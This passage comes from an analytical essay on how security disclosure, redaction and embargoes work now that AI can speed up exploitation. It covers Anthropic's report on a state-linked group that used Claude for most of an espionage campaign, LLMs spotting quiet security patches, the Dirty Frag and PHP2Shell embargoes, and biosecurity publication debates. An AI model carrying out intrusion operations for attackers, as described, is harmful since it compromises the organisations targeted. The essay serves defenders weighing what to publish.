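The last job in the table, checking a vendor's claims, caused an argument in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a group that had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into "a handful" of them. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002, linked it to the Chinese state, and estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

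The report divides the campaign into six phases. In one example, Claude works for one to four hours, then a human spends two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The report describes the parts of the attackers' framework in general terms and lists the types of tools they used, such as network scanners and password crackers. But it doesn't name the tools, give any server addresses, domain names or file hashes, or explain how Anthropic identified the group.

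Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the techniques in Anthropic's report were all off-the-shelf and that existing detections covered them. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes his conclusion that "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report." In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, djnn, an offensive security specialist, said such reports usually contain domains, hashes, techniques mapped to MITRE's catalogue, the attackers' tools and some recommendations. djnn also asked how a response team was supposed to recognise an AI agent in its network.

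Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but wanted prompts, code samples and an account of what went wrong. Her request is riskier than Beaumont's because working prompts could have helped other attackers get the same help from a model, while a list of server addresses would have been almost useless to a copycat.

mbgsec (2025), a security practitioner's blog, made both complaints at once. Readers could not look for this group in their own networks, yet the report gave enough of a blueprint for a capable hacker to reproduce the approach. If that is right, Anthropic held back the part that was safest to publish.

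The complaint that Anthropic's report gave attackers a blueprint is hard to test. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part of the operation, and the report doesn't explain how to do it. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. But it added that anyone can now download frameworks that do much of the same job, so the spread doesn't show that anybody learned the method from the report.

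Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the missing indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with the company. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," he told CyberScoop. Anthropic had also notified the authorities and affected organisations, so the victims it had identified probably knew about the attacks. But a chemical manufacturer that had no such agreement, and that Anthropic had not noticed among the targets, had no way to check its own logs for the indicators.

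Such a company could still use the report. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* calls disclosures like this one marketing, but it also recommends using them to brief boards and plan exercises, and points out that only the AI companies can see this activity. Since Anthropic describes peaks of several operations per second, a security team could check whether its alarms would go off if somebody tried stolen passwords on many systems at machine speed. But it could not block the group's servers or find out whether the group had already been inside.

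Defenders also could not judge whether Anthropic had blamed the right country. A commentary in SC Media, a trade publication, noted that the report did not explain how Anthropic made the attribution and that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed it. Klein gave CyberScoop some of the reasons: overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of known Chinese groups, the choice of targets, and operators who kept office hours and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Attackers can fake office hours fairly easily. Shared infrastructure is better evidence, but nobody can check it without the addresses.

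Other companies had included more detail in their reports on AI misuse. The Stack cites the security firm Volexity, which a month earlier had published both indicators and TTPs for a suspected Chinese group that it believed was using language models. Anthropic later published more detail too, though it is unclear whether the criticism was the reason. In June 2026 it published a study of 832 banned accounts that mapped their behaviour to MITRE's catalogue. Its September 2026 report gives indicators for several groups, including some of the internet addresses they worked from.

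### What happened when people disclosed more

A single report can show what readers were missing, but not whether disclosure helps or harms defenders overall. Economists and information-systems researchers have studied this question for software flaws, using data from years before attackers or defenders had language models.

Disclosure may benefit defenders by embarrassing a software maker into acting. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang estimated that public disclosure made a maker about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Shape of Code (2016) later plotted public data from the study, covering flaws from 2001 to 2003, and the simple curve did not show faster patching for publicly disclosed flaws. A simple curve can mislead because the disclosed and undisclosed flaws may differ in other ways. For example, if researchers tend to go public when a maker ignores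 them, public flaws will look slow to fix even if publicity helps.

Disclosure and patches also attract attackers. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used honeypots (decoy machines that record attacks) to compare attacks on secret flaws, flaws published without a patch, and patched flaws. On average, patched flaws attracted the most attacks. When a patch was the first public sign of a flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. Withholding the written details does not prevent that jump if attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch.

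The largest study, Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), examined 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. It compared full disclosure, in which a flaw goes straight to the public, with disclosure to the maker or security vendors first. After full disclosure, attacks started sooner, spread to more of the firms and ended sooner, but the total number of attacks was about the same.

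In their summary for the LSE, Ransbotham and Mitra suggest that attacks ended sooner because defenders had also acted sooner, and attackers stopped targeting a flaw once exploiting it no longer worked. They don't conclude that limited disclosure is better.

The same number of attacks can still do different amounts of harm, because an alert records an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts either way. If most come late, when 80% of machines have the patch, about 200 reach a vulnerable machine. If most come early, when only 50% have it, about 500 do. If full disclosure also leads administrators to patch faster, so that 70% of machines have the patch by then, about 300 do. The study shows that the attempts came earlier, but the harm depends on how much faster administrators patched.

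The effect of full disclosure was also stronger in periods when researchers reported more flaws overall. Mitra and Ransbotham think attackers may time their attacks for when security staff are busy. The stronger effect may matter more now that the number of disclosures is rising quickly.

AI could overturn several of these results. Limited disclosure delayed attacks partly because attackers needed time to work out what the advisory omitted. If a model can compare two versions of a program and draft an exploit within hours, that delay shrinks, and so does the difference between limited and full disclosure. Attackers also gave up on old flaws because their time was better spent elsewhere. An attacker with hundreds of cheap agents can keep trying an old flaw on the few machines that still have it, so attacks may no longer end sooner after full disclosure.

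Publicity may also speed up patching less if makers are already overwhelmed by reports, though AI can help them write patches too. The jump in attacks after a patch seems least likely to disappear, because attackers such as the owner of exploit_agent have automated the step that causes it.

None of these studies measured what a proof of concept adds to an advisory that already explains the flaw. An advisory and a working exploit can both count as full disclosure, so an average across the two doesn't show what defenders would lose if an author removed only the exploit.

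### Defenders' models read reports too

Withholding a detail from a public report now also keeps it from defenders' AI. Chakraborty and colleagues at Microsoft made one of the few attempts to measure what defenders gain from giving threat reports to models. Starting from 37 public reports and detection references, they re-enacted attacks on Linux machines and cloud systems and collected the logs, which also contained ordinary, harmless activity. An agent had to find the relevant report, work out which logs mattered and write a rule that caught the attack. The test covered 50 tasks and 16 model configurations.

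Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an overall score of 0.637 out of 1. The quality of the finished rule accounts for 65% of the total, and the model scored about 57% on that part. The agents were useful as assistants, but a company that installed their rules without checking them would have missed things. Newer models should do better.

Chakraborty and colleagues also took away the tools that gave the five best models access to threat intelligence, and the scores fell significantly. The drop is weaker evidence for detailed reports than it seems, because an eighth of the score is for finding the right report, and an agent that can't retrieve any loses those points automatically. On the other hand, the task instructions already told the agent what behaviour to look for, sometimes quite precisely, so the test would understate how useful the reports are to an analyst who starts with nothing.

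To decide what to redact, an author would need a different comparison, in which the same agents write rules from a full report and from a shortened one. If the rules were equally good, the author could leave out the paragraphs cut from the shortened version with little harm to these defenders.

### Which details to drop, and who should still get them

Trend Micro's Robert McArdle thinks reports can leave out some paragraphs. After his team's experiment with the Earth Alux report, he suggested to Williams that authors ask whether the reader needs a low-level detail or whether "we want to show off our analysis". He told ITPro that a report should announce the attack, give the main facts people need to defend themselves and explain the wider context, but doesn't always have to explain in full how the attacker implemented the malware. ITPro reports that Trend Micro has taken this advice.

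In the teiss column *Agentic AI as a cyber-threat*, McArdle goes further and asks companies to test their research before publication and, if necessary, make it "LLM safe". The test takes little effort and would catch obvious mistakes, but it only shows what current models can do with a report. The report may stay online for ten years, and later models may be able to use passages that current ones can't.

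In his column, McArdle also tells companies to think about whom they share with, but he sees a danger in his own side of the argument. If vendors exchanged the details privately, he told Williams, "You'd end up creating a second-class tier of defenders." The people who most need the information often have no partnership with a large vendor. Anthropic's handling of the GTG-1002 indicators divided defenders in this way.

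Tim Chase of Orca Security, whom Williams also interviewed, would accept restricted sharing for critical infrastructure, through programmes that verify their members, and open reporting for everyone else. He argues that attackers will share with each other anyway. Some do, but some ransomware groups seem to keep their exploits to themselves, and a published report could give their methods to rivals who would not otherwise have had them.

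In SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, Douglas McKee, director of vulnerability intelligence at the security company Rapid7, argues for publishing even working exploits. He says well-funded attackers write their own exploits whether or not researchers publish theirs, so secrecy mostly leaves defenders unable to test their detections and controls. He adds that security vendors can now give a proof of concept to a model and get detection rules within seconds.

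McKee offers no measurements, and his opening example weakens his argument. In December 2025, attackers used a public proof of concept for the React2Shell flaw to target more than 50 organisations within hours. He concedes that unskilled attackers run public code they don't understand, and these attackers gain the most from a finished exploit. Rules written in seconds also help only if they work and somebody installs them. His argument is strongest for flaws that capable attackers are already exploiting, because a proof of concept then helps defenders catch up.

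McKee and McArdle are mostly talking about different kinds of publication, so they disagree less than they seem to. An administrator can use a proof of concept to check whether a patch worked. Few companies have a comparable use for a full account of how a backdoor's code works, since they can detect the backdoor by its commands, files and network traffic. The exceptions are teams that rehearse attacks and vendors that take malware apart, but many of them can get a sample of the malware.

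## How do security teams redact and delay, and does it still work?

Security teams have several established ways to keep a detail from attackers. Most are older than language models, and they differ a good deal in how much they actually hide.

| Practice | What it hides | From whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Light Protocol label | Anything from one paragraph to a whole report | Anyone outside the circle that the label names | Until the author relaxes the label |
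| Disabled links and addresses | Nothing | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Withheld proof of concept | Working exploit code | The public | Usually days or weeks after the patch |
| Staged publication | Technical details | Everyone except the maker and the finder | Often 90 days, sometimes longer |
| Restricted partner sharing | Details of a coming patch | Everyone outside the programme | Hours or days |
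| Cryptographic commitment | The whole finding | Everyone except the finder and the maker | Until the finder reveals it |

### How each practice works

The Traffic Light Protocol is a set of labels that show how widely readers may share a document. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains it. Red limits sharing to the named recipients, amber to their organisation and its clients, and green to the wider security community, while clear allows sharing with anyone. A stricter form of amber excludes the clients. No technical control enforces the labels, so they work only if recipients respect them.

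Even careful people can now break an embargo by accident if they type details of an undisclosed flaw into a language model. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, an open-source developer, wrote to a security mailing list that AI companies may train their models on what users type, including such details. Dahlman (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that this should not be the main concern, because the private lists linked to that forum allow embargoes of at most 14 days and training a new model takes much longer. He was more worried about AI tools with weak security, and about recipients in general, any of whom might leak.

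Security teams disable malicious links in their reports, for example by putting brackets around the dots, so that nobody opens one by mistake. The practice was never meant to stop attackers, and anyone who wants the real address can restore it in seconds.

Security teams withhold a proof of concept to give people time to install a fix, but that time can be very short. On 17 July 2026, WordPress released updates for two flaws that together let an outsider run code on a website. The security company Wordfence withheld further technical details from its *PSA* (2026) while sites updated. Other people's exploit tools appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub within hours, according to Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress*, and one of the researchers behind the discovery then published the full account. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, describes a similar case with the software library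 Fastjson, in which researchers mentioned a flaw in public and others had working exploits before the full write-up came out.

Under staged publication, whoever finds a flaw sets a deadline in advance. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-days, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker meets the deadline, the team normally publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to update. Chainguard, which sells ready-made software packages with security fixes, also publishes after 90 days but allows up to 14 more if a fix is on its way, according to its *Terms and policies*.

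In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it publishes a notice about a week after reporting a flaw. The notice names the vendor and the affected product, and gives the date of the report and the date the deadline expires. This gives companies that build the affected code into their own products more time to prepare. The notices contain no technical details, and in 2025 they probably gave attackers little to work with. The risk has grown since then, because a model can now search a named product for a flaw with little effort. Still, a product name is a much weaker hint than a description of the flaw, particularly if the product has millions of lines of code.

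Microsoft's Active Protections Program gives security companies details of coming patches so that they can have detection rules ready on release day. In July 2025, attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software around the time of a patch, and Microsoft investigated whether someone in the programme had leaked details. The following month, it said that members in countries where companies must report flaws to the government, including China, would no longer receive proof-of-concept code, and would instead get a general written description at the same time as the patch. The later date is probably the more useful restriction now, because it removes the head start even though an AI model can often write the missing code from a description.

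A cryptographic commitment hides the most. The finder writes up the flaw, runs the document through a hash function to get a short fingerprint, and publishes only the fingerprint. When the finder later releases the document, anyone can recompute the fingerprint to check that the text hasn't changed. Anthropic did this in April 2026 for flaws that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found and that makers had not yet fixed. Nobody can recover the document from a good fingerprint, however capable their AI model, if the text is too long or random to guess. Publishing the fingerprint proves that the document existed by that date, but it doesn't prove that the flaw is real or serious, and it gives defenders nothing to act on.

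### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

Linux developers often use another kind of redaction, publishing a fix openly without mentioning that it concerns security. In spring 2026, an outsider recognized one of these as a security fix within two days.

The episode began with Copy Fail, a nine-year-old flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. The flaw became public around the end of April. Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, immediately saw that the fixes did not go far enough. Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* describes his discovery, Dirty Frag, as a pair of flaws with a similar effect on all major versions of Linux.

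According to *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (Kaufman, 2026), Kim shared a patch the same day and told a closed list of Linux security engineers how serious the problem was. This is standard procedure for Linux, especially for networking code. Anyone could read the patch, so the embargo, which was due to end on 12 May, covered only the knowledge that the patch mattered.

Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported one of the two flaws nine hours after Kim did. Kaufman takes this as a sign that someone who finds a flaw can no longer expect to be the only one who knows about it for 90 days. But Copy Fail had just drawn researchers to that kind of flaw, so two of them were likelier than usual to find the same one. The gap between reports would probably be longer for a flaw in code that nobody is talking about.

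According to Kim, the fix entered the public code on 5 May. Brad Spengler, a Linux security specialist, then said publicly that the bug belonged to the same class as Copy Fail. A developer who goes by SiCk read the fix, recognised what it repaired and built a proof of concept, which he published on 7 May. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, an email to the same mailing list, SiCk (2026) says he had no contact with anyone inside the embargo and had never heard of the 12 May date.

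That ended the embargo five days early. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reports that Kim released the full details on 7 May, before all the patches were ready. Linux distributors had to rush out their patches.

SiCk apologised to Kim but denied breaking an embargo, since he had used only public material. He has a point. Stricter rules for the people on the closed list would not have stopped him, because he wasn't on it. But he was speaking only about his own code, and other code was circulating too.

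The episode is weaker evidence about AI than Kaufman's title suggests. SiCk doesn't mention using a model, and Spengler had already pointed out which change to look at. Sam James, a developer of the Linux distribution Gentoo, replied to SiCk that the case "tells us a lot" about how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits. Two days is quick, but a single case can't show how much faster people have become.

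The fix may also have introduced another flaw. A third related flaw, Fragnesia, became known about a week later. *Re: Linux kernel LPE* (Schaumann, 2026) passes on a message in which Kim says that the 5 May fix accidentally opened it, leaving machines exposed for about nine days. If so, the people who updated fastest were exposed to Fragnesia first. But the people who published a demonstration wrote that Fragnesia affected every version that Dirty Frag did, which would make it older than the fix.

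### Can a model spot a quiet fix?

Kaufman ran a small test of whether a model would have recognised the fix as a security patch. He gave the public change to Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with no web search, and asked each one whether it looked like a security patch. All three identified it right away. He then gave them only the changed lines of code, to simulate developers publishing less. Gemini's answer was a definite yes, ChatGPT's was probably yes, and Claude's was probably no.

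Kaufman calls this "a very quick test". He ran each model once, had no control group, and tells readers not to rely much on the comparison between models.

The biggest problem with Kaufman's test is that it had no control group, so a model that flagged every change as a security fix would also have passed. The test therefore doesn't measure how often a model wrongly flags ordinary changes, which affects how useful it is to an attacker. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 changes to a program are security fixes, and that a model recognises 90% of them but also flags 10% of the ordinary changes. It would flag 18 real fixes and 98 false ones, so about one in six flagged changes would be a real fix. If it flagged half of the ordinary changes, only about one in 28 would be.

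He also argues that examining every change has become more attractive because so many security fixes are now coming out. The same arithmetic supports this. If 100 of the 1,000 changes were security fixes, the first model would correctly flag 90 of them and wrongly flag 90 other changes, so half of its alarms would be right without any improvement in the model.

Recognising a fix is also only the first step towards an attack. The patch-reading system that Google found, exploit_agent, did not need a model for that step because it waited for announced patches.

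### A longer embargo: the PHP flaws

PHP runs WordPress, Drupal and a large share of other websites, so the two flaws that Wiz and others found in PHP in 2026 were a serious threat. The press called them PHP2Shell. Unlike Kim, the PHP developers kept their fix private while they worked on it.

According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer found the first signs of the more serious problem in 2024 while fixing something else. Nobody knew a practical way to exploit it. Each possible repair had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs, and the security team made decisions by consensus. Work stopped and restarted for months, which the foundation calls "a structural failure".

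On 11 August 2026 Calif, which was auditing PHP, reported a working attack, and OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day. The foundation calls OpenAI's report independent, though Calif's audit was part of an OpenAI programme. Wiz followed on 24 August. The foundation says the fix became its top priority on 11 August, but according to Wiz's timeline, which Willison reproduces, PHP acknowledged Wiz's reports and began work on a coordinated fix only on 21 September.

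A PHP fix takes a long time to reach users because the project publishes source code and most people get their copy from someone else. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), a security engineer at the PHP Foundation describes who needed the patch in advance. Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and the maintainers of the official PHP packages on Docker Hub, a widely used software library, all had to prepare their own versions. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large hosting companies. The team also worked with firewall companies such as Cloudflare to block attacks on sites that had not yet updated.

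The team planned to release everything at 14:00 UTC on 22 October, 72 days after Calif's report. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the two CVE numbers began to circulate online with a wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score. The source was a forum user who, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, did not know about the restrictions. No technical details leaked at that point. PHP published its advance warning at 19:30 and moved the release a day earlier. Calif's accidental video appeared about half an hour after the warning.

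Chainguard then published packages containing the fix more than six hours before the new release time. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of exploits justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't hold up. Dusch objected that anyone can now turn a patch, or even a finished program, into an exploit much faster than before. Publishing early protected Chainguard's customers but exposed everyone else to whatever attackers could learn from its packages.

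| | Dirty Frag | PHP flaws |
|---|---|---|
| The fix before the embargo ended | Public | Private, shared with distributors |
| Planned end of embargo | 12 May | 22 October |
| Actual end | 7 May | 21 October |
| What ended it early | An outsider understood the fix | The CVE numbers leaked |
| Patches on that day | Incomplete | Ready |

The PHP embargo lasted ten weeks and ended only one day early, even though several groups had found the problem. That counts against the view that long embargoes no longer work at all. But Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches came out. EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026) reports that Amazon could not tell whether the attempt would have worked on a real system. It may have come from somebody who found the flaws independently or who had seen the embargoed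 material.

InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending release day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to check that they had it. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. An extra day's notice might have kept some of those sites online.

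The aftermath mattered more than the lost day. By 22 October, more than 41 million PHP services on the internet were running affected versions and about 1 million were running fixed ones, according to figures in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026). These figures may overstate the danger, because distributors sometimes add a fix without changing the version number, and not every affected server is easy to attack. But somebody had already built a scanner to find vulnerable machines, so attackers could list targets before they had a working exploit.

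For a few days, attackers mostly didn't have a working exploit. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass attempts started soon after the patches, but on 23 October dozens of experts told Greig that none of them had succeeded. Most of the circulating exploits worked only in laboratory conditions, because servers normally shuffle the layout of their memory to make such attacks harder. VulnCheck had found a way past this protection and called the work "far from trivial". By 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) was reporting 24 compromised firewalls and a breach of a network linked to the US government, in attacks it ties to China.

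In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) thinks the case had the same elements as a famous one from 2008. The researcher Dan Kaminsky had found a flaw in the system that translates website names into addresses, and many companies secretly prepared fixes for release on the same day. Kaminsky asked others not to speculate about the flaw for a month, but its details came out after about two weeks. People could evidently work out a flaw from its patch without AI. Moussouris expects many more disclosures that involve several organisations, because people using AI to find flaws are now examining the same widely used code.

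### What people want to change

In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes Madhavapeddy, the OCaml maintainer who reported probes within ten minutes of a patch, on the need for a new way to handle open-source flaws. Several approaches are possible, and they differ in whom they help.

An embargo protects users before there is a patch, while redaction protects those who have not installed it yet. If attackers need 30 days after a patch to build an exploit, an administrator who updates within two days is never exposed, and one who takes 60 days is exposed for 30. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the fast administrator is exposed for one day and the slow one for 59. Faster exploits therefore do the most harm to administrators who patch slowly, and changing only the embargo does little to protect them.

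#### Very short embargoes

Kaufman favours very short embargoes that get even shorter over time. He argues that long embargoes make a flaw seem less urgent than it is and limit who can work on the fix. He also argues that AI can help defenders finish within embargoes that would once have been too short to be useful.

The case for delaying publication depends on how often other people find the same flaw. To use invented numbers, if the chance of that is 0.1% a day, it comes to about 9% over a 90-day embargo. If AI raises the daily chance to 1%, the total rises to about 60%, and the embargo would have to shrink to nine days to bring it back to 9%. A second finder isn't necessarily an attacker, though, and Chen, OpenAI and Wiz all reported what they found.

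A nine-day embargo would not have been enough for PHP, whose developers had to repair the same mistake in many places and then get the fix to every major distributor. Users who patch slowly would gain nothing after the release and would face more emergency updates, some poorly tested. If their distributor wasn't ready on release day, they could not update until it was.

#### No embargo for flaws found with AI

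Stanley was "sorely tempted" to go further. He suggested assuming that if one researcher used a language model to find a flaw, others can easily do the same, so keeping it secret is pointless. His projects were receiving a flood of such reports, and working under embargo takes extra effort.

Dahlman answered that it depends on which model found the flaw. If a small model on a home computer can find it, so can almost anyone. If Anthropic spent tens of thousands of dollars on the search, few others will repeat it soon. That difference has probably narrowed since April, as models have become cheaper, but the cost of the search still seems a better test than whether the finder used AI at all. Dahlman also pointed out that dropping the embargo interrupts developers with one more emergency without producing a fix any sooner. He thought AI was speeding up the reporting of flaws more than their repair.

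This proposal would harm users the most. Without an embargo, everyone who ran PHP would have known about the flaws in August and had no patch to install. Even if public pressure had halved the 71 days the patch took, users would have been exposed for about five weeks, however quickly they installed patches. Some could have switched off the affected settings or taken their sites down, but a small business with no technical staff would probably have done neither.

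#### Fixes that look like routine changes

Louis Nyffenegger, the founder of PentesterLab, proposes better ways to disguise security fixes. Maintainers used to hide a fix among thousands of unrelated changed lines, because few people would read them all. He doubts that this still works, since a model can read every line. Disguising the reason for a change might still work, so he suggests presenting fixes as optimisations or routine cleanups. Maintainers could also do some of the preparatory work in earlier releases, or remove a whole feature that attackers rely on instead of repairing the one faulty line. Nyffenegger isn't sure that open-source projects could do this without giving up the transparency they depend on.

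Kaufman's second trial slightly supports the idea of quiet fixes, because the models were less certain when they saw only the code. But one of the three was still sure, and an attacker can ask several models. Dirty Frag was also fixed quietly, and the secrecy lasted two days.

Disguising a critical fix as a cleanup would seriously harm people who patch slowly. Many of them start with the updates marked as urgent, so they would leave the disguised fix for later, while an attacker with a model may still recognize it. The disguise would most help people whose machines install everything automatically, since they don't need to know which updates matter.

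#### Faster automatic patching

Vendors can also use automatic updates to get fixes installed sooner. WordPress began automatically updating vulnerable sites the day it released its July fixes, so the exploits that appeared within hours mattered less for those sites. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway, who calls for faster repair, large-scale coordination of patches and investment in systems that fix flaws automatically.

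This is the only proposal that speeds up slow patchers, but it can't reach all of them. Hospitals and factories run old equipment that the makers no longer support or that can't be changed without new approval. Once everyone else updates within hours, attackers can build exploits for the systems that are still unpatched, and nobody will have an interest in withholding details to protect them.

Automatic updates can also spread attacks, and they spread mistakes quickly. Fragnesia would be an example of such a mistake if Kim is right about its origin. In September 2026, after criminals had slipped malicious code into a Rust package, Willison recommended waiting a few days before installing new releases so that others have time to notice problems. That is sensible for ordinary updates, but it would have been dangerous for the PHP fix. To follow both pieces of advice, a company has to know which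 releases are urgent, which is another reason to label security fixes clearly.

Firewall rules like those the PHP team arranged with Cloudflare can protect some sites whose owners update slowly. The owners don't have to do anything, but they must already be customers of the firewall provider, and a rule may miss a new version of the attack.

#### Keeping people in charge

Fox (2026) defends the existing approach in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, a Red Hat blog post published five days after the PHP release. Fox argues that the speed of AI does not remove the need for a process run by people and based on trust. Red Hat has an interest in this approach, since it is one of the companies that get patches early. But the PHP case supports Fox's argument, because several distributors had patches ready on the same day, which took weeks of private cooperation.

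A secret gets harder to keep as more people have to share it. If 50 organisations each have a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Another leak happened in November 2026. Space Rogue (2026), in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, complains that other security companies published details of a serious flaw about six hours early, before the maker had released its patch. Space Rogue's employer, Semgrep, had used its advance notice to prepare protection for its own customers.

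Coordinators could punish such companies by leaving them out next time. That wouldn't deter somebody like SiCk, who never joined an embargo, or a forum user who repeats a CVE number without knowing that it is secret. A well-run process gives slow patchers an update that has had more testing and that their distributor has ready, but it doesn't make them install it. While they wait, attackers can study the patch.

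### Which redactions still buy time

A redaction delays attackers only if the missing fact is hard to find elsewhere, and for open-source software the patch is the obvious place to look. A vague advisory or an unrevealing label on the change now delays a capable attacker by hours or days. PHP's developers gained ten weeks by keeping the patch itself private. Makers of closed products may get somewhat longer after release, because attackers have to compare compiled programs instead of source code, but Dusch's warning applies to them too.

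Withholding a proof of concept still helps when an exploit needs more than knowledge of the flaw. The WordPress exploit apparently needed nothing more, and other people's tools appeared the same day. The PHP patch showed attackers where the mistake was but not how to get past the memory protection, which delayed most of them for several days. An author who has solved a problem like that should withhold the solution for longer than the description of the flaw.

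Leaving a victim's passwords and internal addresses out of a report, or the mistake that exposed an intruder, may keep them from attackers for years, because a patch never contains them. A finding published only as a cryptographic commitment also stays hidden until somebody discovers the flaw independently or the maker fixes it. Leaving out the design of a piece of malware is less certain to work. No software update reveals the design, but copies of the malware may be on many victims' machines, and anyone who obtains one can ask a model to help take it apart.

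## How has biosecurity decided what to publish?

A software maker can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, but a new vaccine or drug takes months at best and usually years. Nobody can recall a virus that has started to spread, or a paper that explains how to make one. Biologists are therefore warier of publishing than programmers are, as Shevlane and Dafoe noted.

The earlier calculation for a single published detail depends heavily on the stakes. Suppose a deliberate pandemic would cost $10 trillion, and publishing a paper would save defenders $10 million. Publication then does more harm than good if it raises the chance of such a pandemic by more than one in a million. Nobody can estimate a probability that finely. The benefits can be as large and as uncertain, because a paper that helps officials notice a natural pandemic early might also save trillions. Two careful people can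 therefore disagree about whether to publish the same manuscript.

On a Microsoft Research podcast, Tessa Alexanian of the non-profit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) points out that a biological threat can't hurt anyone until somebody physically makes it. This gives defenders in biology one advantage, because they can put checks at that stage, whereas malware is ready to use as soon as somebody has written it.

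### The bird flu papers

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam submitted a paper about H5N1 bird flu to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*. Each group had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely passed between people, but by early 2013 it had killed 364 of the 615 people with confirmed infections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*.

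The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. The board had no legal power over publication (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In December 2011 it recommended that the journals print the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The journals and researchers agreed, but *Science* wanted a written plan for getting the missing details to scientists who needed them. NIH, the US medical research agency that had funded the work, said the government was working on secure access for people with "a legitimate need" (NIH, 2011).

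That system never appeared. A World Health Organization panel, which favoured full publication, saw legal obstacles to such a system. Countries share flu samples under an agreement that promises them some of the research's benefits, and they might stop sharing if the results became secret. American export law was another problem. According to the Congressional Research Service, research can lose its exemption from export controls if the government insists on a security review before publication.

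In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its mind. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's after further revision. The majority thought that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, that the data might help officials watch for dangerous strains, and that secrecy could damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's data could be misused right away and that the benefits for surveillance would come slowly.

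*One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports a more practical reason from Ken Berns, a member of the board. He said redaction had failed because there was no good international way to pass on the details and "no agency was willing to take it on". If so, the case is little evidence about whether redaction was right in principle, because nobody tried a workable form of it. *Nature*'s editors nevertheless decided that in future they would not consider redacting key details or giving them only to selected readers.

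The dispute also pushed American officials to act earlier. NIH hadn't realised that its grants were producing such results until the researchers submitted their papers. Under a new policy in March 2012, agencies had to look for dangerous projects before and during the research. When NIH checked 785 projects on the germs and toxins the policy listed, it classed ten as a serious concern. Reviewing so few is manageable, and a funder can still change an experiment before it begins.

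### A secret toxin, and a virus published in full

In October 2013, a team led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health announced what it believed was the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years. Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known, and the team thought no available antitoxin worked against the new type. GBH's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) reports that Arnon asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* to publish without the genetic sequence, and the editors agreed. CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* called this a "highly unusual move". The team had consulted several government agencies, but Korch's *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* (2014) reports that the review of the manuscript did not result in a recommendation to withhold the sequence.

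The journal planned to add the sequence once an antitoxin existed. Its deputy editor told the reporter Helen Branswell that scientists needed to hear about the discovery promptly. Fouchier asked why the team hadn't waited for an antitoxin and then published everything.

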